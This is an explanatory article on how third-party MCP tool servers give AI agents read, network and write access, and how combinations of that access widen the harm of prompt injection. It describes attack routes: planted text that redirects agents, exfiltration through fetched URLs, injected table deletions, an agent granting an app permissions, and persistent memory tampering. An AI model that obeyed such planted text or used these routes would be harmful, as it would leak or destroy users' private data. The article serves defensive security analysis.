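# Permission scoping for third-party tool servers used by AI agents: what read, network and write access allow in combination

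## What does an AI agent gain when a tool server is connected?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function that another program runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing a file or fetching a web page. The model itself only produces text, so an agent can act on the world only through tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gives agents a common way to discover and call tools that separate programs offer. Those programs are called tool servers, and third parties write many of them.

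Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), every model provider needed a custom connector for every data source, which *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes as a multiplication problem. MCP removed that need, and its use grew quickly. The maintainers' July 2026 release post put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP also changed who connects the systems. This used to take an engineer who read the interface's specification and reviewed its security properties. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that an end user can now do it alone, often without a clear idea of how much access the agent ends up with.

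### The parts, and the path of one call

The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, is called the host. It connects to the tool servers, passes messages between them and the model, and asks the user for approval. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that maintains the connection to that server only.

A server can run locally or remotely. The host can launch a local server as a child process on the user's machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host reaches it over HTTP. The project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives a server for the local file system as an example of a local server and one from the error-tracking service Sentry as an example of a remote server.

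A local server is ordinary software, so unless something confines it, it can normally do whatever the user's account can do. It can also open network connections, since "local" describes only where the program runs. The March 2025 specification, as hosted by Glama (2025), warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". A remote server cannot directly access the user's disk, but its operator receives every argument the agent sends, can change the code at any time without the user installing anything, and acts on the user's accounts with whatever credential the user has granted (often an OAuth token).

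Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, shows the whole path of a call using a weather tool as its example. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns an entry with a name, a one-sentence description and an input schema that requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code. The host adds the entry to a single registry of tools from all connected servers and gives the model that registry. If the user then asks about the weather in New York, the model writes a call with the tool's name and "New York" as the location. The host intercepts the call, may ask the user to approve it, and routes it to the right server. The server runs its code and returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes an answer.

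The model sees a tool's description (its name, schema and text) and, after a call, the result. The server supplies both, and the model never sees the server's code. A server may also add annotations, which are optional labels for how a tool behaves, but hosts must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. If the weather server logged every query or read a file before answering, the exchange would not show it.

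Two further details reduce the user's control. First, the specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can choose and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The Model Context Protocol chapter recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny calls. Second, the list of tools can change while the agent is working. A server can notify the host of new or altered tools, and the host then typically fetches the new list and updates the tools available to the model.

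### One context for everything

MCP separates servers from one another. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history. So a weather server cannot query a mail server connected to the same host.

When an agent is connected to a mail server and a weather server, the model sees results from both in one context, along with the user's request and the tool descriptions. It can copy a passage from a mail result into the argument of a weather call. This moves data from one server to the other, even though each server has handled a valid request. Errico and colleagues observe that isolating networks likewise gives limited protection once an agent talks to servers on both sides.

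Here, a session means one run of an agent with a shared context and a set of connected tools. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent. A server therefore receives individual calls, and only the host has the whole sequence.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A shared context is risky because models don't keep instructions and data strictly apart. Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The person who plants it doesn't need access to the agent, only the ability to write something the agent will later read, such as a support ticket, an email, a calendar entry or a public web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page, so the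 attacker doesn't need to pick a target.

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a version of this problem in a compiler that had the right to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that right told the compiler to put its debugging output in the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone misleads into using authority they lack themselves.

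A customer who files a support ticket has no login for the company's data warehouse, but an agent that reads the ticket may have one through a connected tool. Errico and colleagues describe attackers who use the agent to reach systems they cannot reach themselves. The warehouse's access check would not stop such an attack, because the credential is valid and the agent is entitled to use it.

### How well current models resist

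Resistance to attack has improved a great deal and is now high for the best models. The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were selected because they worked across many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against the least robust GPT-5.6 variant. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the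 company's most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

A model that has seen similar attacks before looks more robust than it is when tested on a fixed set, so Anthropic also tests with attackers that adapt. In coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios.

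The averages hide large differences between settings. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test, but in 29.7% in a browser test without safeguards, where at least one attack succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in the browser test. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a similar difference for Opus 4.6. No attacks succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth. New releases do not always improve on earlier ones. An analysis published by Simula found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections.

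A rate of 0.2%, or even zero, may be good enough for many everyday uses, but it is different in kind from a security boundary. An operating system that denies a program access to a file denies it every time, whatever text the program has just read, and if the check fails, someone can find and fix the bug. A model's resistance is a rate measured on particular attacks in particular settings, and attackers can keep trying. The failures also seem to cluster. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded independently at the single-attempt rate of 3.1%, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%, which suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than average and others much harder, and whoever deploys an agent does not know which kind they have.

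A test run with no failures can also mislead. If the true failure rate were 2% of scenarios, a run of 129 scenarios would still show no failures about 7% of the time. In its report on the browser result, The Decoder also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The published attack success rates may well overstate the danger to any one user on any one day. Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who optimises directly against the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. But the rates don't measure how much harm a successful attack would cause, which depends on what the agent is able to do.

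### Five capabilities, least privilege and blast radius

Connected tools give an agent a handful of capabilities. It helps to name these by their effect, because a tool's label may not accurately describe what it does.

| Capability | What it lets the agent do | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | Bring into the context something outsiders should not see | Searching a mailbox, querying a customer database |
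| Taking in untrusted content | Bring into the context anything an outsider could have written or altered | Opening a web page, reading a support ticket |
| Sending data out | Make data reach someone outside the intended audience, through what is called an outbound channel | Sending an email, posting a public comment |
| Writing | Create, change or delete stored data | Editing a file, updating a record |
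| Executing code | Run commands or programs | Using a command line, running a script |

The everyday terms "read", "network" and "write" correspond only roughly to the capabilities in the table. Network access usually covers two of them, bringing text in and sending data out. Even a tool that only fetches pages sends data out, because whoever runs the site receives the address it requests. A read-only mailbox tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email the user. Code execution can provide all the other capabilities, within whatever restrictions apply to the process. The programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" refers to one agent having the capabilities in the first three rows of the table.

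The classic remedy for excess authority is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. It suits conventional software because a developer can read the code to work out what the program will need. The rule is harder to apply to agents because, as Errico and colleagues explain, nobody can determine beforehand the exact sequence of tools an agent will call, and that flexibility makes agents useful. A user typically connects a server once, with many possible tasks in mind, and then gives the agent one of them. Errico and colleagues find that MCP tools often hold more authority than they need.

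Blast radius measures the damage that excess could allow, meaning everything a misdirected agent could read, send out, change or destroy. It applies to the session as a whole, because a misdirected agent can use any tool it holds. A model that resists injection better will be misdirected less often, but the blast radius shrinks only when someone removes a tool, narrows a grant or adds a check. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the customer support system for everyday work. Even when the manager asks only for a summary of new support tickets, the agent can still reach the warehouse and the email account while it reads what customers wrote.

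## Where are a tool server's permissions set, and how broad are they in practice?

The product manager in that example controls only part of what the agent can do. An administrator created the warehouse account that the connection uses. The operating system controls which files a local server can open, and a firewall may control which machines it can reach. The host controls which tools are available to the model, and the manager may be able to approve individual calls. These layers define permissions in different terms, and none of them covers everything the agent can do.

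| Layer | Who sets it | What it can express | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential the server holds (token, OAuth scope, database role) | The user or an administrator, within the choices the service offers | Which operations and data are allowed within one service | Which program is using it, and for what purpose |
| Operating-system rights of the server's process | Whoever launches the server; by default it gets the host's own rights | Which files, programs and connections the process may use | What a request over a permitted connection does |
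| Network reach | Whoever runs the firewall or proxy | Which addresses the server may contact | Whether the data going there is private |
| Tools exposed to the model | Whoever configures the server and the host | Which named functions the model can call | What the code behind a name does |
| Approval of each call | The user, or a rule the user has set | Yes or no to one call with particular inputs | What the server does with those inputs |

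A credential can be only as narrow as the issuing service allows. GitHub (2026) lists the OAuth scope that each tool requires in version 1.4.0 of its tool server, released in June. Fetching the log of an automated build and starting a build both require the "repo" scope. A user who gives an agent a classic GitHub token so that it can explain failed builds is therefore also giving it a credential that can start new ones. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant the two permissions separately.

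The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts warn users that a local server runs with the host's operating-system privileges, and that hosts start such servers with restricted access to files and the network. Neither step is mandatory, but a host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get approval before running it.

Network rules mainly control which addresses a server can contact, so a rule that lets a server contact a mail service lets it send any message there. Since the July 2026 revision, requests over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, and Model Context Protocol notes that gateways, programs that filter traffic between hosts and servers, can use that name to authorize calls. A server can also request that chosen inputs appear in headers. In an example from Model Context Protocol's tools chapter, a tool runs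 SQL, the standard language for database queries, and its header shows the region but not the query. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore confine the tool to one region but could not distinguish a lookup from a deletion.

The last two layers are closest to the model. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes every tool that can write, even one the user has requested by name, but the token keeps its original permissions. Per-call approval lets a person consider why the agent wants to do something. The tools chapter recommends that hosts show the inputs before each call to prevent data leaks, but a record number or an address may mean little to someone who hasn't followed the earlier calls.

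### Which limit holds

An action goes through only if every enforced layer permits it. If a token can write to all of a company's repositories but the server runs in read-only mode, the agent can read those repositories but can't change them. If instead the token is read-only and the server's write tools are switched on, the model can call those tools, but GitHub will reject the calls.

A server's read-only mode and a read-only GitHub token give the same protection against a misdirected model. If the server itself is at fault or another program gets hold of the token, read-only mode gives no protection, because it is part of the server's own code. The token's limits still apply, because GitHub checks them on every request, whoever sends it.

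The list of tools a server shows is a poor guide to what its token allows. GitHub's server hides any tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but with a fine-grained token it shows every tool and relies on GitHub to refuse what the token doesn't allow (GitHub, January 2026). A user whose fine-grained token can read a single repository may therefore see a longer list than one whose classic token can write to hundreds.

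Each server added to a session increases the session's total permissions, even though the layers around each server restrict what that server can do. Only the host and the user are well placed to consider the servers together.

### MCP authorization from 2024 to July 2026

MCP at first had no authorization of its own and, according to Errico and colleagues, no authentication mechanism. The March 2025 revision added an optional authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one program to act on an account at another service without giving it the password. The user approves the request at an authorization server, which issues a token with certain scopes. The framework is still optional.

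The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol gave tool servers the role of accepting tokens issued by an authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also required clients to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another. The November revision added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and ask for more when a call needs them (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

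The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly tightened the rules on which authorization server a client is dealing with. A client must check the issuer's identity, if the response includes it, before exchanging an authorization code for a token, and must keep credentials from different authorization servers apart (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The revision phases out the older method of automatic client registration in favour of a client description published at a web address. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) counts six refinements to authorization and finds no fundamentally new concept.

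Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client now gains permissions as it needs them. When a client calls a file server without a token, the server rejects the call and returns the scope required, "files:read". The client sends the user to the authorization server, the user agrees, and the client repeats the call with a token. When the agent later tries to save a file, the server rejects the call and returns "files:write". The client should then request both scopes together so that it doesn't lose the first. The flow has no step for giving up a scope, so if the user agrees, the new token allows both reading and writing for as long as it is valid, even if the agent never needs to write again.

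The first request can also be broad, because the client asks for every scope the server advertises if the server's refusal doesn't specify one. According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, this is because general-purpose clients usually can't judge which scopes they need, while the user can decide on the consent screen. But the same guidance lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake. If a developer makes that mistake and also leaves the scope out of the refusal, clients will ask for every possible scope, and the consent screen will be the only check left.

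### What the July 2026 revision leaves to servers and hosts

The authorization rules cover only the link between the host and the server, and only over HTTP. A local server that communicates over standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment, usually from a setting or file the user has filled in. The rules also don't determine which credential a server uses to reach the database or service behind it, so a server could require a token with very narrow permissions from the client and then run every query with an administrator's password.

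Other limits depend on the developers of servers and hosts. The Model Context Protocol's tools chapter requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but gives hosts no way to check that they do. Human approval is still recommended, not required. The revision also deprecates Roots, through which a client told a server which directories to work in, and suggests using tool inputs or the server's configuration instead.

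Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision shifts security work from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the model a handle, which is a piece of text that the model passes back with later calls. Kale warns that a handle exposed through prompt injection works as a valid credential. For a server that authenticates its callers, this would be true only if the server violated the security guidance, which forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication. Kale is right about servers without authentication, for which the tools chapter acknowledges that anyone who has the handle can use it, and recommends making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

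Errico and colleagues cite research by Knostic that found over 1,800 servers without authentication on the public internet. Kale cites an April 2026 scan by Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed there. The two numbers don't show a trend, because Censys counted all reachable services, some of which may have required a login.

Companies can also use enterprise-managed authorization, which the July revision made an official extension. According to Descope, a vendor of login software, it lets a company's identity provider control access. The company can then decide centrally who may connect to which server, but this doesn't narrow the permissions of the account that the server uses for its own database.

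### What database servers ask for

A study of database servers, *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), gives the best measure of how broad those accounts are. It started with 10,862 MCP server records from two public collections and identified 272 repositories that work with SQL databases. The researchers retrieved 254, and the other 18 were private or unavailable.

The study compared the authority each server requested in its documentation with the authority its code used, and sorted both into three classes. "Read-only" covers reading rows, "write" covers inserting, updating or deleting them, and "admin" covers changing the structure of the database, managing its accounts or having unrestricted access. The study identified the requested authority from setup instructions, grant statements and connection settings, and the authority used from the SQL in the source code, the code that assembles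 queries, and calls to database libraries. A server counted as over-provisioned if it requested a higher class than its visible operations needed.

By this measure, 207 of the 254 repositories (81.5%) requested too many privileges. Forty-seven explicitly asked for root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contained only operations that select or insert rows. One recommended a superuser account for a server that only reads three tables of metadata.

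The researchers also found hardcoded credentials in 46 repositories (18.1%), including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. They excluded placeholders and examples that couldn't log in to anything. Anyone who can read the repository can read these credentials, and a credential deleted from the current code may remain in the repository's history.

The 81.5% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the comparison leaves out queries that exist only at runtime, so a server with a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes may appear to need less authority than its users expect of it. It could be too low because the three classes miss a lot of excess authority. A server doesn't count as over-provisioned if it only inserts rows but its account can also delete them. Nor does it count if it needs three tables but its account can read three hundred,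 although that difference matters a great deal for private data.

The study also measures documentation, which may differ from what people deploy. An administrator can ignore the instructions and create an account with narrower permissions, and the study counts an abandoned project as much as a popular one. The result is best read as the share of projects whose instructions, if followed, result in more authority than the visible code needs.

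### Shared credentials and a ceiling for each process

Excess authority is harder to contain when several servers share an account. A database applies permissions to the account that logs in, so if a reporting server and a maintenance server use the same account, the reporting server can do everything in the database that the maintenance server can.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an analytics server that was meant only to read data but held an administrative credential. After adversarial text entered the agent's context, the server sent an administrative command and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as an operation by an authenticated account.

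The obvious remedy is to give each server a separate account with only the rights it needs. Ma and colleagues call this a strong baseline but say it requires coordinating the server, its deployment and the database. Public servers often accept an existing connection string or come with advice to use a broad service credential, which makes it easier to share an account.

Their system, MAP, adds a limit outside both the server and the database. Whoever deploys a server gives its process a ceiling of read-only, write or admin. If P(p) is the ceiling of process p, and C(m) is the class of the operation in message m, the rule is:

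Allow(p, m) if and only if C(m) ≤ P(p), where read-only < write < admin.

MAP applies this rule in the Linux kernel when a process sends data. It first checks whether the process has a ceiling and whether the data is going to a known database. If both are true, it finds the SQL in the message, classifies it by its first keyword, and compares that class with the ceiling. Unrecognized keywords count as admin. If the operation exceeds the ceiling, the kernel rejects the message before queuing it for sending, and the server gets an error.

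The kernel is a useful place for this check because it can both identify the sender and inspect the message. A database proxy can read the SQL, but when local processes share a credential, it generally can't identify which one sent the query. Standard Linux access controls such as AppArmor can identify the process but don't normally distinguish one SQL operation from another. An operation that passes MAP's check must still pass the database's own permissions, so MAP can only reduce what a server can do.

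Ma and colleagues could run 123 of the 254 servers. They set each server's ceiling by reading its code, and the legitimate operations they tried still worked. On the servers that asked for superuser-level rights, MAP blocked every injected operation above the ceiling, even though the credential allowed it. In a separate test, MAP classified all 2,000 queries correctly, and none of the operations it denied appeared in the database logs.

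The check added 28 microseconds to mean query latency, an increase of 4.4%. Latency at the 99th percentile rose by 725 microseconds, or 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. An agent usually waits far longer than a millisecond for its model to choose the next call, so its user wouldn't notice the delay. The lost throughput could matter on a busy server with many users.

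MAP is designed for a server and database that run on the same machine, but many companies use databases hosted elsewhere. It inspects only supported query messages for MySQL and PostgreSQL, and leaves other traffic to the database's own controls. Someone also has to choose the right ceiling, and the same ceiling applies to everyone who uses a given server process.

The three classes are also coarse. A server that only needs to insert rows gets a write ceiling, which also lets it delete them. In the demonstration, a read-only ceiling protected the table of users from deletion, but it would still have let the server read every name and email address and pass them to the model. Preventing leaks of private data depends more on which tables an account can read than on whether it can change them.

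### Tool counts and tools that arrive later

A credential can stay the same while the tools that use it change, as with GitHub's server. In July 2025, the server's documentation listed all toolsets (groups of related tools) as the default. By October, GitHub (2025) had cut the default to five toolsets, covering basic context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users. The whole server had more than 90 tools, according to a count from late 2025. The June 2026 version has 20 toolsets, with a few more in the edition that GitHub hosts, and the same five are on by default.

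The number of tools is a poor measure of how much a server can do, partly because GitHub has merged many of them. In late October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined the tools for creating and updating issues into one called "issue_write", and three tools for managing sub-issues into another. The two new tools could do the same things as the original five. Merging can also make approvals broader. If a host stores approvals by tool name, a user who allows "issue_write" to create one issue also allows the agent to edit existing ones.

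GitHub made many of these changes to save space in the model's context. In December, GitHub (2025) reported that loading only the three to ten most used tools cut context use by about 60–90% compared with the default toolsets. This saving gives users a reason to follow least privilege even if they aren't thinking about security. A shorter tool list reduces the number of actions a misdirected model can take, although the token keeps all its permissions.

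A server can change its list of tools after the user has approved its installation. The reply that contains the list includes how long it should be treated as fresh, which is five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example. The protocol's tools chapter recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model has, but it doesn't require them to ask the user again when a new one appears. The consent dialog for one-click installation covers the command that starts the server, which can stay the same when the tools change.

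A server can also offer new tools when the client gains a new scope. The specification lets a server limit its tool list to what the client's token permits, so a file server could start offering write tools once the client has gained "files:write". The user has at least agreed to that scope. If the existing token is already broad enough, however, a new tool works immediately and the user may see no prompt. For example, a server that has only read records through an administrative account could add a tool that deletes them, and the database would accept its commands.

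Users can limit which tools a server offers through configuration, where the server supports it. With GitHub's server, the keyword "all" turns on every available toolset, which would include any that GitHub adds later. Listing individual tools by name keeps new ones out, but a listed tool could still gain new operations. Some tools combine several operations and take the choice of operation as an input, so a later version could add more under the same name.

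## What can go wrong with each combination of read, network and write access?

Credentials, read-only modes and tool lists each limit one server, but a misdirected agent can use every tool in its session. What the agent can do is therefore the union of what its connected servers allow:

Capabilities(session) = Capabilities(server 1) ∪ Capabilities(server 2) ∪ … ∪ Capabilities(server n)

The union should also include tools built into the host, such as a command line. A March post by the protocol's maintainers on tool annotations describes the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can do. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, likewise warns that anyone who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools (Shen, Toyoda and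 Leung, 2026).

The combined set of permissions grows slowly as a user adds servers, but the number of ways to combine tools grows faster. A session with ten tools that read private data and one that sends messages has ten pairs that could move data out, and a second sending tool makes it twenty. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that only 2 of 1,360 servers had tools for taking in outside content, reaching private data and sending data over the network, so checking servers one at a time would rarely find all three together.

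Phones have the same problem, although their operating systems control permissions app by app. In *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026), a malicious app without permission to read private data obtained it through an agent that could see the data in another app and enter it into the malicious one. The sandbox and permission checks kept working throughout. In another pattern, the app led the agent to a system dialog, where the agent tapped "Allow" and gave the app access to the user's contacts. An agent that can change permissions can therefore add to the combined permissions during the session.

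### Threats that come from combining tools

Several threats in MCP-38 exist only because an agent combines tools. A "parasitic toolchain" links tools that are harmless individually, such as a file reader and a web client, into a path for stealing data. "Privacy inversion" combines facts that aren't sensitive on their own. In one of the catalogue's examples, a calendar shows an appointment with a doctor, location data places the user in a medical building, and public records list the doctor as an oncologist. An audit that assessed each source separately could rate all three as low risk.

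*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework called MCPShield, which includes 23 attack vectors. Six of them belong to the "composition surface", the risks that appear when servers, tools and agents work together. One is capability chaining, which the paper illustrates with a tool that reads files and another that sends email. Another is context bleed, in which information from one server inadvertently ends up in a request to another.

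MCPShield also tries to define safe behaviour formally. Its "privilege boundedness" property requires an agent's effective permissions to stay within both what the agent has been granted and what its active tools declare:

Effective(agent) ⊆ Granted(agent) ∩ (Permissions(tool 1) ∪ … ∪ Permissions(tool k))

Acharya and Gupta write that this property defends against capability chaining, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. An agent allowed to read a file and send email can email that file to a stranger without exceeding its permissions.

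A second property, data confinement, comes closer. It assigns security levels to data and servers, and lets data cross from one trust domain (a group of servers under a common policy) to another only if the destination's level is high enough or someone has authorized the release. But the framework treats communication within a domain as trusted. If a code-hosting server with both private and public repositories forms one domain, the property would not stop an agent from copying private code into a public issue. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that MCPShield is a theoretical design that nobody has implemented or tested.

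### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can read private data, takes in text that an outsider could have written, and can send data out. Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, which makes it easy to assemble the combination by accident.

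All three parts are necessary for this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without untrusted content the outsider has no means of instructing the agent. If the agent has no outbound channel, it may follow the planted instruction and collect the data, but the outsider never receives it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a conjunction:

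Exfiltration requires S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Here S is access to a secret, T is the activation of a trigger, A is the authority to act, E is a permitted outbound channel, and R is an adversary able to receive or decode the result. The formula concerns models with hidden malicious behaviour, but it also fits prompt injection if planted text is the trigger. A more robust model makes T less likely. Removing the outbound channel makes E false, so the theft fails however persuasive the planted text is.

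In a September post, Willison (2025) considers the outbound channel generally the easiest part to remove. Vendors had fixed most of the attacks he had listed in June by restricting that channel. Users who combine servers themselves can't count on such a fix, because no vendor controls the whole set.

Some tasks need all three parts of the trifecta. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the internet for a newly reported vulnerability and checks whether a company's training code uses the affected library. This agent may legitimately have access to both the company's model weights and the web. Attacks rarely succeed against the most robust current models, so the paper overstates the danger when it calls the trifecta "unconditionally exploitable".

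### The eight combinations

The trifecta concerns theft, so the table below also covers damage to data and effects that outlast the session. "Read" means access to private data, "network" means being able to send something outside, and "write" means being able to change stored data that outsiders can't see. The rows without untrusted content assume honest servers, so the harm there comes from the model's mistakes or unclear requests. Each entry gives the worst plausible outcome.

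| Access | Untrusted content | Confidentiality | Integrity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No stored data in reach | A wrong answer | None |
| None | Yes | No stored data in reach | An answer slanted by an outsider | None after the session |
| Read | No | Private data in an answer that the user then shares | A wrong answer | None |
| Read | Yes | An outsider influences what the agent reads, but no tool sends it out | Slanted advice based on real private data | Planted text stays at its source for later sessions to read |
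| Network | No | The user's own words go to the wrong recipient | Mistaken messages in the user's name | Nobody can reliably recall what was sent |
| Network | Yes | An outsider receives the conversation | Fraudulent messages in the user's name | Nobody can reliably recall what was sent |
| Write | No | No direct leak | Mistaken changes or deletions | Damage lasts until someone restores the data |
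| Write | Yes | No direct leak | Changes or deletions chosen by an outsider | Planted instructions in files or memory affect later sessions |
| Read + network | No | Private data goes to the wrong recipient | Mistaken messages that include private details | The disclosure is permanent |
| Read + network | Yes | Theft of anything the agent can read | Convincing fraud that uses private details | Stolen passwords and keys work until someone revokes them |
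| Read + write | No | Private data copied to a place with more internal readers | Mistaken changes to whatever the agent finds | Damage and extra copies remain |
| Read + write | Yes | Private data collected where a later session could send it out | Changes aimed at the most important records | Planted instructions that draw on private details |
| Network + write | No | The user's own words go to the wrong recipient | Mistaken messages and changes, or a faulty download | Damage lasts until someone repairs it |
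| Network + write | Yes | An outsider receives the conversation | Malicious downloads and changes chosen by an outsider | Malicious files and planted instructions remain |
| All three | No | Private data goes to the wrong recipient | Mistaken messages, changes or deletions | The disclosure is permanent, and damage lasts until repaired |
| All three | Yes | Theft of anything the agent can read | Changes, deletions and removal of evidence | Theft repeats until someone finds what was planted |

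The table combines several published accounts and fills the gaps between them by inference. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious result of prompt injection, which supports the entries for agents with no access or only read access. Its example of a hijacked agent that sends phishing messages to the user's friends supports the network row. For write access, Shen and colleagues describe injected instructions that delete files or modify databases, and others that alter an agent's long-term memory and so affect all future sessions.

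The read-and-network row is based on Willison's trifecta and on *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which studies skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. The paper defines ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, one of which is reading files plus sending data over the network. It rates that pair as high severity, or critical if the agent can also access credentials. It treats exposure to untrusted content as the route for an attack rather than as a capability, so the table gives untrusted content its own column.

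The read-and-write row is mostly inference, based on the observation in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent's memory can gather facts from many earlier interactions and expose them all to one compromised run. For network and write access together, Anthropic says in its account of sandboxing for Claude Code that network isolation stops a misdirected agent from downloading malware.

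*ASTELD* (2026) describes the full combination in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's device. An outsider whose text reaches the agent can make it send out private files, install software and edit its own memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. The entries without untrusted content are based on MCPShield's context bleed and on Meta's warning that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes.

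Write access is the main way one bad session can affect later ones, so an agent that can't send anything out may still set up a leak through another agent that can. The table's rows that combine network access with trusted content rarely apply, because replies from the open web count as untrusted. They apply only if the agent exchanges data with a short list of trusted addresses.

### Tools that do more than their labels suggest

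OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a manipulated model could leak an email address or a document title by fetching a page with that information in its web address. Whoever runs the site could then read it in the server's logs. The user may see nothing, because the request can happen while the agent loads an image or previews a link. OpenAI also checks searches in its Deep Research product to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party.

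Limiting the agent to well-known sites gives only limited protection, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent web crawler has already seen the exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. This check protects only against leaks through the address, and the page itself may still contain planted instructions. An audit should therefore count an unrestricted fetching tool as both a source of untrusted content and an outbound channel. Shen and colleagues cite a Docker analysis in which 33% of tools allowed unrestricted network access.

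**Writing to a shared place.** A write tool can leak data if outsiders can read the destination. For example, creating an issue publishes its text if the repository is public, but not if it is private. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists messaging, ticketing, storage and export tools as places where an agent may forward what another tool has read. The risk is greater if the recipient, channel or address is a free-form field, because the model can then fill in any destination. Even a log can leak data if an outsider can later read it. Changing a document's sharing settings can also expose data without moving it.

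A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so an agent that reads it needs only an outbound channel to complete the trifecta. Meta suggests letting the agent process only mail from trusted senders. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks how to separate untrusted spam from private mail when both are in the same inbox. The sorting would have to happen before the model reads any mail, because a model that opens a message to judge its sender also reads the text. Filtering by sender can also fail when a trusted sender forwards a stranger's message.

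Development tools have the same double role. According to a post on the blog Pursuit Of Laziness, a bug ticket may contain private data, and a company's code is private too. An agent that reads a customer's ticket and then searches the web for the error message may therefore have all three parts of the trifecta without opening any source files.

**Running a command line.** An unrestricted command line gives an agent read, network and write access, so it belongs in the last rows of the table. *Model Context Protocol* reports that a single injected instruction can make any agent with a command line leak data, whether an MCP server or the host provides it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one agent's command tool can create, edit or delete files wherever its host or sandbox permits, and that the sandbox is off by default.

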